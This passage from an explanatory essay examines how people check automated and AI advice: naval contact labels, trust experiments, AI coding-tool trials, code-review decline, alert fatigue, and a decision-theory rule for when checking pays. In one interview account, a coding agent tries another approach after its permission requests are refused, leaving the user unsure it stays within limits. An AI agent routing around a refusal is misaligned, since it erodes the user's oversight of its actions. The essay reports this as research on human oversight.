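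The experiments differ in how well they meet this standard. Skitka's is fairly convincing. The gauges were accurate and on the same screen, so a check took only a glance, and participants who neglected them did not track the target significantly better. In the 1993 experiment, participants had to manage fuel as well as steer an aircraft, so neglecting a reliable routine might have been sensible. Neglect is harder to justify for participants whose routine was constantly unreliable.

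Experimenters also present wrong advice much more often than a system in use might give it. Half of the cases in the flawed arm of Qazi's trial came with wrong advice, as did 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment. This is reasonable for studying what happens when advice is wrong, because a trial with one error in a thousand would need an enormous number of cases. But it exaggerates the average loss from a more accurate system.

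*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a different result from a randomised trial with far fewer errors, in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without an AI system's help. The system displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Pathologists did harm by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 observations, about a tenth of the occasions on which they could have done so, and with the AI's help their diagnoses improved more often than they got worse. These pathologists were already examining each specimen, so they had the evidence against a wrong prediction in front of them, whereas a naval operator who sees only a label has to look for it.

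If each error lowered accuracy by 37 points, as in the rough estimate from Qazi's trial, an error rate of 2.3% would lower average accuracy by less than one point. This assumes that people respond to rare errors as they do to common ones. They may be less prepared for rare errors, in which case each would lower accuracy by more, although there would still be far fewer of them.

Sometimes people would do better to accept more of a system's answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer and its cited sources from a program built on a language model. The wrong answers were the program's own, not errors inserted by the experimenters. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No control group reconsidered the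 questions without the program, so a second look may account for some of the gain.

Judged by accuracy alone, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study trusted the program too little. The study's counts for each combination of right and wrong answers imply that the program was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had accepted every answer. In 61 decisions, a physician started with a wrong answer, saw the program's right one and still finished with a wrong one. Physicians gave up a right answer after the program offered a wrong one in only 17 decisions.

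Yet most of those 17 decisions came from physicians who thought that a cited source supported the program's answer. The physicians had to judge whether the sources did so, which is a form of checking. When they were right and the program was wrong, they gave up their answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they saw support in a source, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw none. The study cannot show that the sources changed their minds, since a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read the sources more generously. But these physicians had looked at evidence before giving up their answer, and the program had supplied that evidence.

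## How constant checking arises and what it costs

Constant checking often begins when an operator notices an error, even a harmless one. When the naval operators' system labelled a fast ship as an aircraft, they could easily correct the label. But an operator who has seen one absurd label may start to question the sensible-looking ones too.

### What a visible error does to trust

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with a simulated process-control plant. Participants' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. They also monitored it more when they trusted it less.

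Losing trust over a harmless error can be reasonable, because the same fault could do harm next time. If a program mistakes a fast ship for an aircraft because it gives too much weight to speed, it may also mistake a slow aircraft for a ship. Losing trust becomes a problem when an operator treats one error as evidence about everything the program does.

Among Muir and Moray's participants, distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. A naval operator who doubts a program's aircraft labels might similarly come to doubt its hostility labels, but still trust the radar. Doubting both kinds of label makes sense if they share a source of error. If they don't, the operator will be checking hostility labels because of a fault that cannot affect them.

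According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), earlier experiments showed that a failure lowers trust much more than a success raises it. In one of them, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurising plant for 50 trials and introduced pump faults on the 26th and 40th.

Because failures lower trust more than successes raise it, an operator could keep checking even a fairly accurate system. Suppose each success the operator sees adds one point of trust and each failure removes ten. If the system is right nine times in ten, an operator who checks everything gains nine points and loses ten over every ten hypotheses, so trust keeps falling. An operator who checks nothing rarely sees a failure, so trust keeps rising. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how two operators using the same program could end up at opposite extremes of trust.

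In some later experiments with simulated plants, failures had relatively small effects on trust, and trust recovered after further use without errors. How trust develops is uncertain. In Muir and Moray's account, it rests at first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust.

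Unpredictable errors may be especially damaging to trust. This would explain why a small variable error affected trust as much as a large constant one in the Muir and Moray experiment that Simpson and Brander cite. If a pump always delivers 20% less than its setting, the operator can set it higher and stop worrying. A pump that randomly delivers up to 5% too much or too little does less damage, but no fixed correction works, so the operator has to keep watching it. Similarly, an operator who knows that one label in ten is wrong, but not which one, may check all ten. Most of the naval operators were unsure whether their system was predictable, so they had this reason to check constantly, although they rarely opened its explanations.

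*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people react in the same way to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images on request. In the experiment, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

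The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, because such errors seem more surprising. But the average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

These bids fell by only six cents between one error and five, so they don't suggest that people overreact to each additional error. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of twenty. Participants in every group bid less than that, perhaps because they disliked risk or doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool. Every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment cannot show how much the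 first one lowered bids. It also measured willingness to pay for the tool, so it shows that errors discourage use but not that they make people check more.

An operator may also check constantly without distrusting the system. Standing orders may require it, or the operator may expect to take the blame for any error that gets through.

### What checking everything costs

Suppose an operator takes 90 seconds to identify a contact from the raw sensor reports and five seconds to read the system's label. If the operator can only check the label by going through the same reports, each contact takes 95 seconds, so the system slows the operator down. The operator might still gain some accuracy, since a disagreement with the label could reveal the operator's own mistake.

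An operator who can get a reliable answer from the officer of the watch in 30 seconds has to identify a contact from scratch only when the label is wrong. If one label in ten is wrong, the average time per contact is 44 seconds, about half the unaided time, even though the operator checks every label. Constant checking cancels the time the system saves when checking a hypothesis means repeating the work that produced it, but not when the check is this quick.

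Checking also takes attention away from other tasks, which an operator who checks constantly may neglect. An operator with forty contacts who spends 90 seconds on each will not get back to the first for an hour, and by then it may have changed course several times.

Checks can also be wrong. Suppose the system labels 95 of every 100 contacts correctly, and the operator's check gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not the system was right. An operator who checks every label and always acts on the result will, on average, correct 4.5 of the 5 errors but overturn 9.5 of the 95 correct labels, leaving only 90 correct. The more accurate the system, the more correct labels a fallible check puts at risk. Operators can limit the damage by changing a label only when they are very certain it is wrong, as the naval operators said they did.

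People tend to give good advice too little weight. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants chose between two possible answers on each trial, sometimes with an automated aid that gave its own answer and an estimate of its certainty. The aid would be right on about 93% of trials if the two answers were equally common and it favoured neither. The experimenters compared the results with mathematical models of how efficiently a person could combine the aid's judgement with their own. Participants did little better than the least efficient models predicted, and they used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgement. This loss came from discounting the aid rather than from slow checks, so an operator could lose accuracy as well as time.

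### How hypotheses pile up

Finally, constant checking causes delays, which are easy to underestimate because a queue can form even when the operator has enough time to check everything. Suppose a check takes 90 seconds on average, so the operator can complete 40 an hour. If 30 hypotheses arrive each hour, checking takes up 75% of the operator's time. A queue can still form because hypotheses arrive unevenly. Several may appear together when a group of aircraft comes into range, and then none may appear for ten minutes. The operator can't check hypotheses before they arrive, so spare time in quiet periods doesn't prevent queues in busy ones.

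The standard formula for the average wait before a check begins is:

average wait = load ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of checks the operator can complete in an hour, and the load is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. With 30 arrivals an hour and a service rate of 40, the load is 0.75. The average wait is the load divided by the difference between the two rates, which is 0.75 / 10 = 0.075 hours, or 4.5 minutes.

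| Hypotheses per hour | Share of the operator's time | Average wait if check times vary | Average wait if every check takes exactly 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 0.75 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes | 2.25 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 6.75 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 30 to 36 hypotheses an hour adds a fifth to the work but triples the wait. At 30 an hour, an average of three checks are ahead of each new hypothesis, including the one in progress. At 36, the average is nine, and nine checks of 90 seconds take 13.5 minutes.

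The formula assumes that hypotheses arrive independently at a steady average rate and that one operator checks every one in order of arrival. It also assumes that check times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are fairly short and a few are very long. If every check took exactly 90 seconds, the waits would be half as long, as the last column shows. The figures are long-run averages. An operator who starts a watch with no backlog will have shorter waits at first, and at 36 hypotheses an hour the average wait could take longer than a whole watch to approach 13.5 minutes.

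Even a wait of 4.5 minutes could be too long. If radar picks up an aircraft forty nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 480 knots, it will arrive in five minutes. If the operator takes 4.5 minutes to get to its label and another 90 seconds to check it, the aircraft will reach the ship a minute before the check is finished. The operator could check the most urgent hypotheses first, but the others would then wait longer. At the one significant change per second in Logica's planning figures, it would take ninety such operators just to match the rate at which changes arrive, and the queue would still grow.

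### When people do worse with the system than without it

Simpson and Brander objected that constant checking might leave an operator performing worse than they would without the system. Several studies have found that help from a machine can make people perform worse, but checking is rarely the only reason.

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments on automated aids and found that an aid with less than about 70% reliability was worse than no aid at all. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, which cites their work, notes that people depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but that below about 75% they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it. Someone who ignored the aid completely would perform about as well as without it, so the loss must come from following wrong advice or from the effort of dealing with the aid. People's continued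 dependence suggests that wrong advice is the main cause.

Checking played a clearer part in a trial with 16 software developers, reported by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI tools were allowed. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

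Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and had to consider the rest before discarding them. In the screen recordings that the researchers analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleaning up would account for about 11 of the 119 minutes.

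Those 11 minutes are more than half of the extra 19, but checking may not have caused half of the slowdown. The 11 minutes also include time spent repairing code. Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing instructions for the AI. Without the reviewing and cleaning up, and with everything else unchanged, the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer.

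Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown: the AI's low reliability, which made so much reviewing necessary; the developers' familiarity with their projects; the size and complexity of those projects; the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about them; and the developers' excessive optimism about the AI. The developers were free to work without the AI whenever they expected it to be unhelpful, so some of the lost time probably came from overconfidence in the tools rather than too much suspicion of their output.

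The original trial also tested only the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the original trial, estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both estimates are compatible with no effect.

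METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026. The original trial is still good evidence that a system can slow people down without their noticing, but not that newer tools still slow developers down.

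The developers in both trials mostly checked the AI's output themselves. In many companies, a colleague also reviews each proposed change, known as a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

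In this case, performance, measured by output, did not fall below the unaided level. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Pull request counts are an imperfect measure of useful work, but the pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't simply dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

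Pull requests that the company attributed to AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so extra rework probably does not explain the delay. The AI pull requests may still have been harder to review in ways that the researchers could not measure. They may also have spent much of the extra time waiting for a reviewer.

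The company's figures resemble the queue example. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If reviewers had originally spent half of their available review time on this work, giving each new request as much time as before would have required 103% of the available time, and the backlog would have grown without limit. In practice, the slowest tenth of pull requests took longer and longer to complete during 2025, then became faster in early 2026. This recovery, He and colleagues found, happened because more requests bypassed careful human review, not because reviewers had become faster.

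### How a duty to check becomes routine approval

An operator who must check everything can shorten the queue by checking less carefully. At 36 hypotheses an hour, cutting the average check from 90 seconds to 60 reduces the average wait from 13.5 minutes to 1.5. Since most hypotheses are right, the hurried checks will usually appear good enough. The operator can then shorten them further, until a check is just a glance at the label and a key press.

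Something like this seems to have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of time for careful review and simply approved most of the additional requests.

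A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it. He and colleagues also did not find that the company was withdrawing a larger share of changes after approval, or that authors had to fix AI-written changes unusually often. These measures would miss many defects, but they show no sudden fall in quality. Automated reviewers had also taken over some of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

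Workload seems to explain the decline in human review better than greater trust in AI does. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those attributed to AI were no less likely to receive a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for open-source projects run by 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The review rate was much lower for what the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, and fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

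Reviewers may also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision). Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 points for Devin, but changed by no more than two points for Codex and Cursor. Among people who had reviewed several agents' work at least five times each, approval rose by roughly nine points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. The study interprets this as a change in the reviewers rather than an improvement in one agent's code. However, all three agents could have improved over the same period, which would justify a higher approval rate.

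Doctors have faced a version of this problem for much longer. Hospital software warns them when a prescription might be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact, and they must either change the prescription or override the warning. A 2006 research review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*. People who see many warnings, most of them unimportant, stop giving each one much thought. The override rate alone doesn't measure how often this happens, because doctors also override warnings that they have read and correctly judged irrelevant. To measure the harm, researchers have to find out how many of the overridden warnings were important.

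Users of AI coding agents face a similar stream of interruptions. An agent may ask for permission before it runs a command, opens a file or installs software, and the user is supposed to review each request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people gave up reviewing these requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval may therefore be a habit, or a way to get on with the work, rather than a sign of growing trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit.

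A user who approves every request without reading it is trusting the agent blindly, and also loses time to the interruptions. An organisation that sees only the record of approvals could easily mistake this for constant checking, because every request has a human decision beside it. Stricter instructions may not help much, since telling participants they must verify directives made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment.

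Some developers of coding agents have responded by asking for approval less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained an automatic mode partly to reduce approval fatigue, and that Copilot and Codex let users grant permission for a whole session. This saves time but removes chances to check the agent's actions, which matters most when an action is irreversible. Users can still pay attention without these prompts. Experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may have stopped judging every step in advance and started watching for signs of trouble, which works only if they notice a problem in time to stop it.

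## How much checking pays

A permission prompt takes the same amount of a user's time whether a coding agent is about to read a file or delete one. A user who wants fewer prompts has to decide which ones to keep, just as a naval operator with forty contacts has to decide which labels to question. In both cases, a check is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, outweighs the time and effort it takes. Writing out this ordinary rule of decision theory shows which numbers matter and leads to some results that are easy to miss.

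### The rule

The rule uses six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the hypothesis is wrong |
| L | The loss from acting on a wrong hypothesis |
| c | The cost of a check |
| d | The chance that a check catches an error, if there is one |
| r | The chance that a check makes the operator overturn a right hypothesis |
| R | The loss from overturning a right hypothesis |

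The time spent checking and the losses from wrong labels have to be measured in the same unit, so someone must decide how many minutes of an operator's time it is worth spending to avoid one wrong label.

An operator who accepts a hypothesis without checking it loses L if it is wrong. An operator who checks it always pays c. The check may also miss an error, which costs L, or spoil a right answer, which costs R. On average:

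cost of accepting = pL

cost of checking = c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)rR

Checking pays when the second cost is lower than the first, which happens when:

p > (c + rR) ÷ (dL + rR)

The right-hand side is the threshold chance of error, at which the expected gain from checking equals the expected loss. The operator loses c + rR by checking a correct hypothesis and gains dL − c on average by checking a wrong one.

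Even if c is zero, checking can do harm when the operator sometimes overturns right answers, so the threshold stays above zero. If c is greater than dL, no hypothesis is worth checking, however doubtful it looks. This happens, for example, when the aircraft would arrive before the check is finished.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Acting on a wrong label means a loss of 100 units, and overturning a right one means a loss of 20. A check catches 80% of errors and overturns 5% of right labels. Of the system's 100 labels, 80 are routine, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and 20 are doubtful, each with a 42% chance, so ten are wrong on average. An operator working without the system would lose 900 units in time and mistakes.

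| | If a check costs 3 | If a check costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Working without the system | 900 | 900 |
| Blind trust | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Constant checking | 590 | 1,090 |
| Selective checking | About 400 | About 500 |

Blind trust costs 1,000 units because the operator acts on all ten errors. At 3 units a check, constant checking costs 590: 300 for the checks, 200 for the two errors they miss and 90 for the correct labels they overturn. The threshold for checking is 4 ÷ 81, or about 5%, so a selective operator checks the twenty doubtful labels and accepts the rest. At 8 units a check, the threshold rises to 11%, which is still between the error rates of the two groups.

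When a check costs 8 units, blind trust and constant checking are both worse than having no system. Simpson and Brander warned that this could happen with constant checking, and the example shows that it can happen with blind trust under the same conditions. But when a check costs 3 units, an operator who checks everything still does much better than one working alone.

Selective checking is the best policy only if the operator can tell the two groups apart. An operator who can't has to treat every label as 10% likely to be wrong. Under the rule, that operator should check everything if a check costs 3 and accept everything if it costs 8, though in the second case switching the system off would be better. Checking twenty labels at random would cost 918 in the first case and 1,018 in the second. The selective operator also checks twenty labels, so the entire saving comes from choosing the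 right twenty. The naval operators, most of whom doubted that their system was predictable, may have been unable to make that choice.

### Discrimination and the threshold

Signal detection theory gives independent measures of how well someone can distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they give one answer rather than the other. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, count this independence among the theory's main advantages. The theory also applies equally to a person, a machine or both together.

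In the theory's account of checking, each label looks more or less suspicious to the operator. Wrong labels look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some right labels look odd. Discrimination is the difference in average suspicion between wrong and right labels, relative to how much suspicion varies within each group. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the operator decides to check.

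The next table uses the same 100 labels, at 8 units a check, for an operator with moderate discrimination. The operator's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart.

| How suspicious a label must look before a check | Wrong labels checked, of 10 | Right labels checked, of 90 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all: constant checking | 10 | 90 | 1,090 |
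| Slightly | 9.3 | 45 | About 735 |
| Moderately | 6.9 | 14.3 | About 630 |
| Very | 3.1 | 2.0 | About 795 |
| No level is enough: blind trust | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Blind trust and constant checking are the two ends of one scale, and neither uses the operator's ability to recognise errors. Telling operators to be more careful, or to trust the system more, can change how much they check but doesn't improve that ability. Changing how much they check can still help. For example, an operator who checks only very suspicious labels would save about 165 units by also checking moderately suspicious ones.

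Operators save more when they are better at telling wrong labels from right ones. The selective operator in the worked example checks 8.4 of the wrong labels and 11.6 of the right ones. That is slightly less checking than in the table's "moderately" row, but the total cost is 500 rather than 630.

The standard theory puts each case in one of two categories, but a program's labels don't always fit either one. A program that labels a neutral warship hostile is right about the type of ship but wrong about its intent. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the operator is about to do with the label. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock proposed a "fuzzy" version of the theory for such cases.

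Operators who have looked at the radar evidence can also combine their judgement with the system's, without making a separate check. For example, a program might be right nine times in ten, in a setting where hostile and friendly contacts are equally common. If the operator's evidence favours "friendly" by two to one and the program answers "hostile", the combined odds are nine to two in favour of "hostile", provided that the operator and the program err independently. The operator should therefore accept the program's answer, because the evidence for "friendly" was weak. If that evidence favoured "friendly" by twenty to one, the operator should keep the original answer.

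According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), previous research suggested that people shift their threshold toward an aid's answer, but by less than they should. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, reports the same inefficient use of advice as *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, whether the aid gave its judgement as a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio or a verbal description.

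Participants in the thesis came closer to the best possible performance when the aid was less reliable. This is a modest achievement, because an aid that is right only 60% of the time can improve performance only slightly. If its answers are barely better than chance, people who ignore them still perform almost as well as possible.

### The system's own threshold

The system also has a threshold, which its designers set. In a program that flags hostile contacts, the threshold is the amount of evidence required to flag one. If it is too low, the program flags airliners, and if it is too high, the program misses attackers. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the program the best balance of detections and false alarms.

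Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that this setting is not the best one for the program and its operator together. In their model, the program raises an alert, and the operator confirms or rejects the alert after examining the data. Both work from imperfect evidence, and their errors partly coincide. Their joint performance depended heavily on how the program's threshold interacts with the operator's way of monitoring.

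Suppose that ten of the contacts that appear in an hour are hostile. At a strict setting, the program flags eight of them and two harmless ones. At a lenient setting, it flags all ten and twenty harmless ones. The operator checks only flagged contacts, and each check takes 90 seconds and always gives the right answer. With 45 minutes, the operator can check all thirty flags at the lenient setting and find every hostile contact. With only 30 minutes, the operator can check twenty of them and, choosing at random, will find fewer than seven hostile contacts on average, compared with eight at the strict setting.

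The better setting therefore depends on how busy the operator is. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by adjusting the program to the operator's workload. They also found that the combined system may reach only a narrow range of detection and error rates, so adjusting the threshold may not produce the balance a designer wants.

Their result comes from a model, so the size of the gain in practice depends on whether real operators behave like the modelled one. But the general point applies to the naval system. The operator who wanted one class of contact shown as "suspect" rather than "unknown" was asking for a lower threshold. Whether that would have helped depends on how many more contacts he would have had to investigate and how many of them were dangerous.

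### How often to look

Operators also have to decide how often to check things that can go wrong at any moment, such as a gauge or a track that was correct ten minutes ago. In 2003, Moray, who had worked with Muir on the process-plant experiments, distinguished three kinds of monitoring. A complacent operator checks less often than is optimal, a sceptical one checks more often, and a "eutactic" one checks at the optimal rate.

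Moray's definition of "complacent" is narrower than the usual one. It concerns only how often someone looks, and it requires a standard to compare that with. In everyday use the word often suggests wilful neglect, as Gemma Innes-Jones notes in a 2012 conference paper quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*.

In a simple case, the standard is easy to work out. An operator looks at a gauge every T minutes, and a fault that appears between two looks goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 minutes on average. If faults are rare and the operator always recognises one on looking, then:

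cost per minute = (cost of a look ÷ T) + (faults per minute × loss per unnoticed minute × T ÷ 2)

Looking more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

T = √(2 × cost of a look ÷ (faults per minute × loss per unnoticed minute))

If a check costs 1 unit, a fault appears once every 200 minutes and each unnoticed minute of a fault costs 4 units, the best interval between checks is ten minutes. Checking every five minutes or every twenty raises the total cost by only a quarter, so an operator doesn't have to be very close to the optimum. If the system becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to twenty minutes. Operators should therefore check a more reliable system less often, but not in proportion to its reliability.

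This relationship does not hold for every task. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled a flight simulation in which participants did several tasks and automation handled one of them. They assigned penalties to how people divided their attention and calculated that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. A deadline could, for example, produce such a result. An operator who has to notice every fault within a minute must look every minute, even if faults are very rare.

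Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time. If growing trust had been making them complacent, they should have become less efficient. The poor monitoring may therefore have had a cause other than complacency, such as participants needing time to learn how to divide their attention.

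The best rate of checking is harder to establish outside the laboratory. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, it is very difficult to define rigorously for air traffic control. A controller watches many things at once, and how much they risk by looking at one depends on what is happening to the others.

### When the operator can do the work instead

The checking rule compares two options, but an operator can often ignore the system and do the task by hand. In the worked example, working by hand costs 9 units per contact on average. Checking a doubtful label costs about 17 when the check itself costs 8, mostly because of the errors that the check misses. If the twenty doubtful contacts are no harder than average to identify by hand, the operator should identify them that way and accept the system's other labels, for a total cost of 340.

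But contacts that are difficult for the program are probably harder for people too. If a doubtful contact takes 25 units by hand and a routine one takes 5, the average is still 9, and selective checking is again the best choice.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this third option in a mathematical model of people working with AI. A worker decides whether to hand a task to the AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the one before. A worker who finds an error redoes the task and may still get it wrong.

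Their condition for checking is close to the rule above, since both require the expected value of the errors caught to exceed the cost of the check. Catching an error is worth less in their model because redoing the task takes effort and doesn't always succeed. But they also assume that a worker never mistakes a right output for a wrong one (r = 0), which makes checking look better than it is when the AI is accurate and the worker's judgement is fallible.

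Workers in the model either do the work manually, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. They switch abruptly from one to another, so a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in behaviour. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises at an increasing rate with the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of the time, and the transition becomes smoother.

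A worker at a switching point is equally well off either way, but the employer can lose a good deal from the switch because its gains and losses are different. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker does the task correctly 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

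For a worker who needs 3 units of effort to do the task by hand and is too poor at spotting errors for checking to pay, these numbers imply the following:

| | Worker's average payoff | Employer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The worker does the task by hand | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| The worker accepts the AI's output unchecked | 3.1 | 4.9 |

This worker trusts the AI blindly without being overconfident in it. The worker knows exactly how often it fails but accepts its output because the saved effort matters more to him or her than the extra failures do. Better information about the AI's accuracy would not change this behavior. The same mismatch can also lead to too much checking. An operator who will be blamed for a wrong label, but not for a delay, has a personal value of L higher than the ship's.

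Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI can lower the quality of weak checkers' work by leading them to stop working by hand. Becoming somewhat better at checking can have the same effect if workers start to delegate before they can catch enough of the errors. Excessive delegation is more common when workers overestimate the AI. When they underestimate it, they do more work by hand, which reduces both the gains and the losses from having the AI.

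In the model, more workers check when their employer rewards checking directly, but the model assumes that the employer can observe their effort. The reviewers who approved pull requests without comment left a record of a review, and an employer who rewarded such records would get more of them but not necessarily more careful reading.

Huang and colleagues use one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases to show how the model could use real data. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. Using the model, the researchers infer that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors.

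That last figure is very fragile. The percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 cases out of 38, so the estimate of how well the clinician checks depends on a difference of one case. The calculation also assumes that the clinician started from the AI's answer and then looked for errors, but with the X-ray on screen, the clinician may have formed an opinion first. Huang and colleagues rightly present the calculation as an illustration rather than a test of their model.

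### When the numbers are uncertain

Operators rarely know the error rate, p. If someone checks fifty labels and finds no errors, p could still be about 6%, since at that rate fifty labels in a row would be correct about one time in twenty. In the worked example, 6% is above the 5% threshold for a check that costs 3, so fifty clean checks don't justify stopping. An operator who stops learns nothing more about p. It can therefore be worth checking a few labels at random, even when the rule is to accept them, to see whether the estimate is still right.

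The loss from an error is at least as hard to estimate, and it can matter more. If acting on a wrong "hostile" label caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, the threshold for a 3-unit check would fall to one in two thousand, and the operator should check almost every such label. But if wrongly rejecting a "hostile" label also caused a loss of 10,000, because the contact might be a missile, the threshold would rise to about 6%. When a check is fallible, high stakes may therefore not justify constant checking if wrongly rejecting a label is as harmful as wrongly accepting one.

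The quantities also tend to change together. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even where it was less accurate. They also cite evidence that checking weakens under time pressure and mental load. On a hard contact, the system's higher chance of error (p) favours checking, but the check takes longer (higher c) and catches less (lower d). Knowing that a contact is hard therefore does not settle whether to check it. A queue also raises the threshold, because each check delays the others.

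Finally, errors may come in clusters, because a faulty sensor can spoil every label that depends on it. For example, a sensor might be faulty on one watch in ten, with half of the labels wrong on those watches and only 1% wrong on the others. The average error rate would then be 5.9%. If the operator checks the first label of a watch and finds it wrong, the chance of an error in the next one rises to about 43%, whereas it falls to 3.6% if the first label is right. These figures assume that the check is never mistaken.

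When errors cluster in certain watches, an operator who questions everything for the rest of a watch after a single error may still be checking selectively. Clustering also makes the first few checks of a watch more valuable than later ones, because they help the operator tell whether the watch is one with many errors. The rule includes only what a check reveals about the label in question, so it leads to too little checking at the start of a watch.

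## Whether overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence

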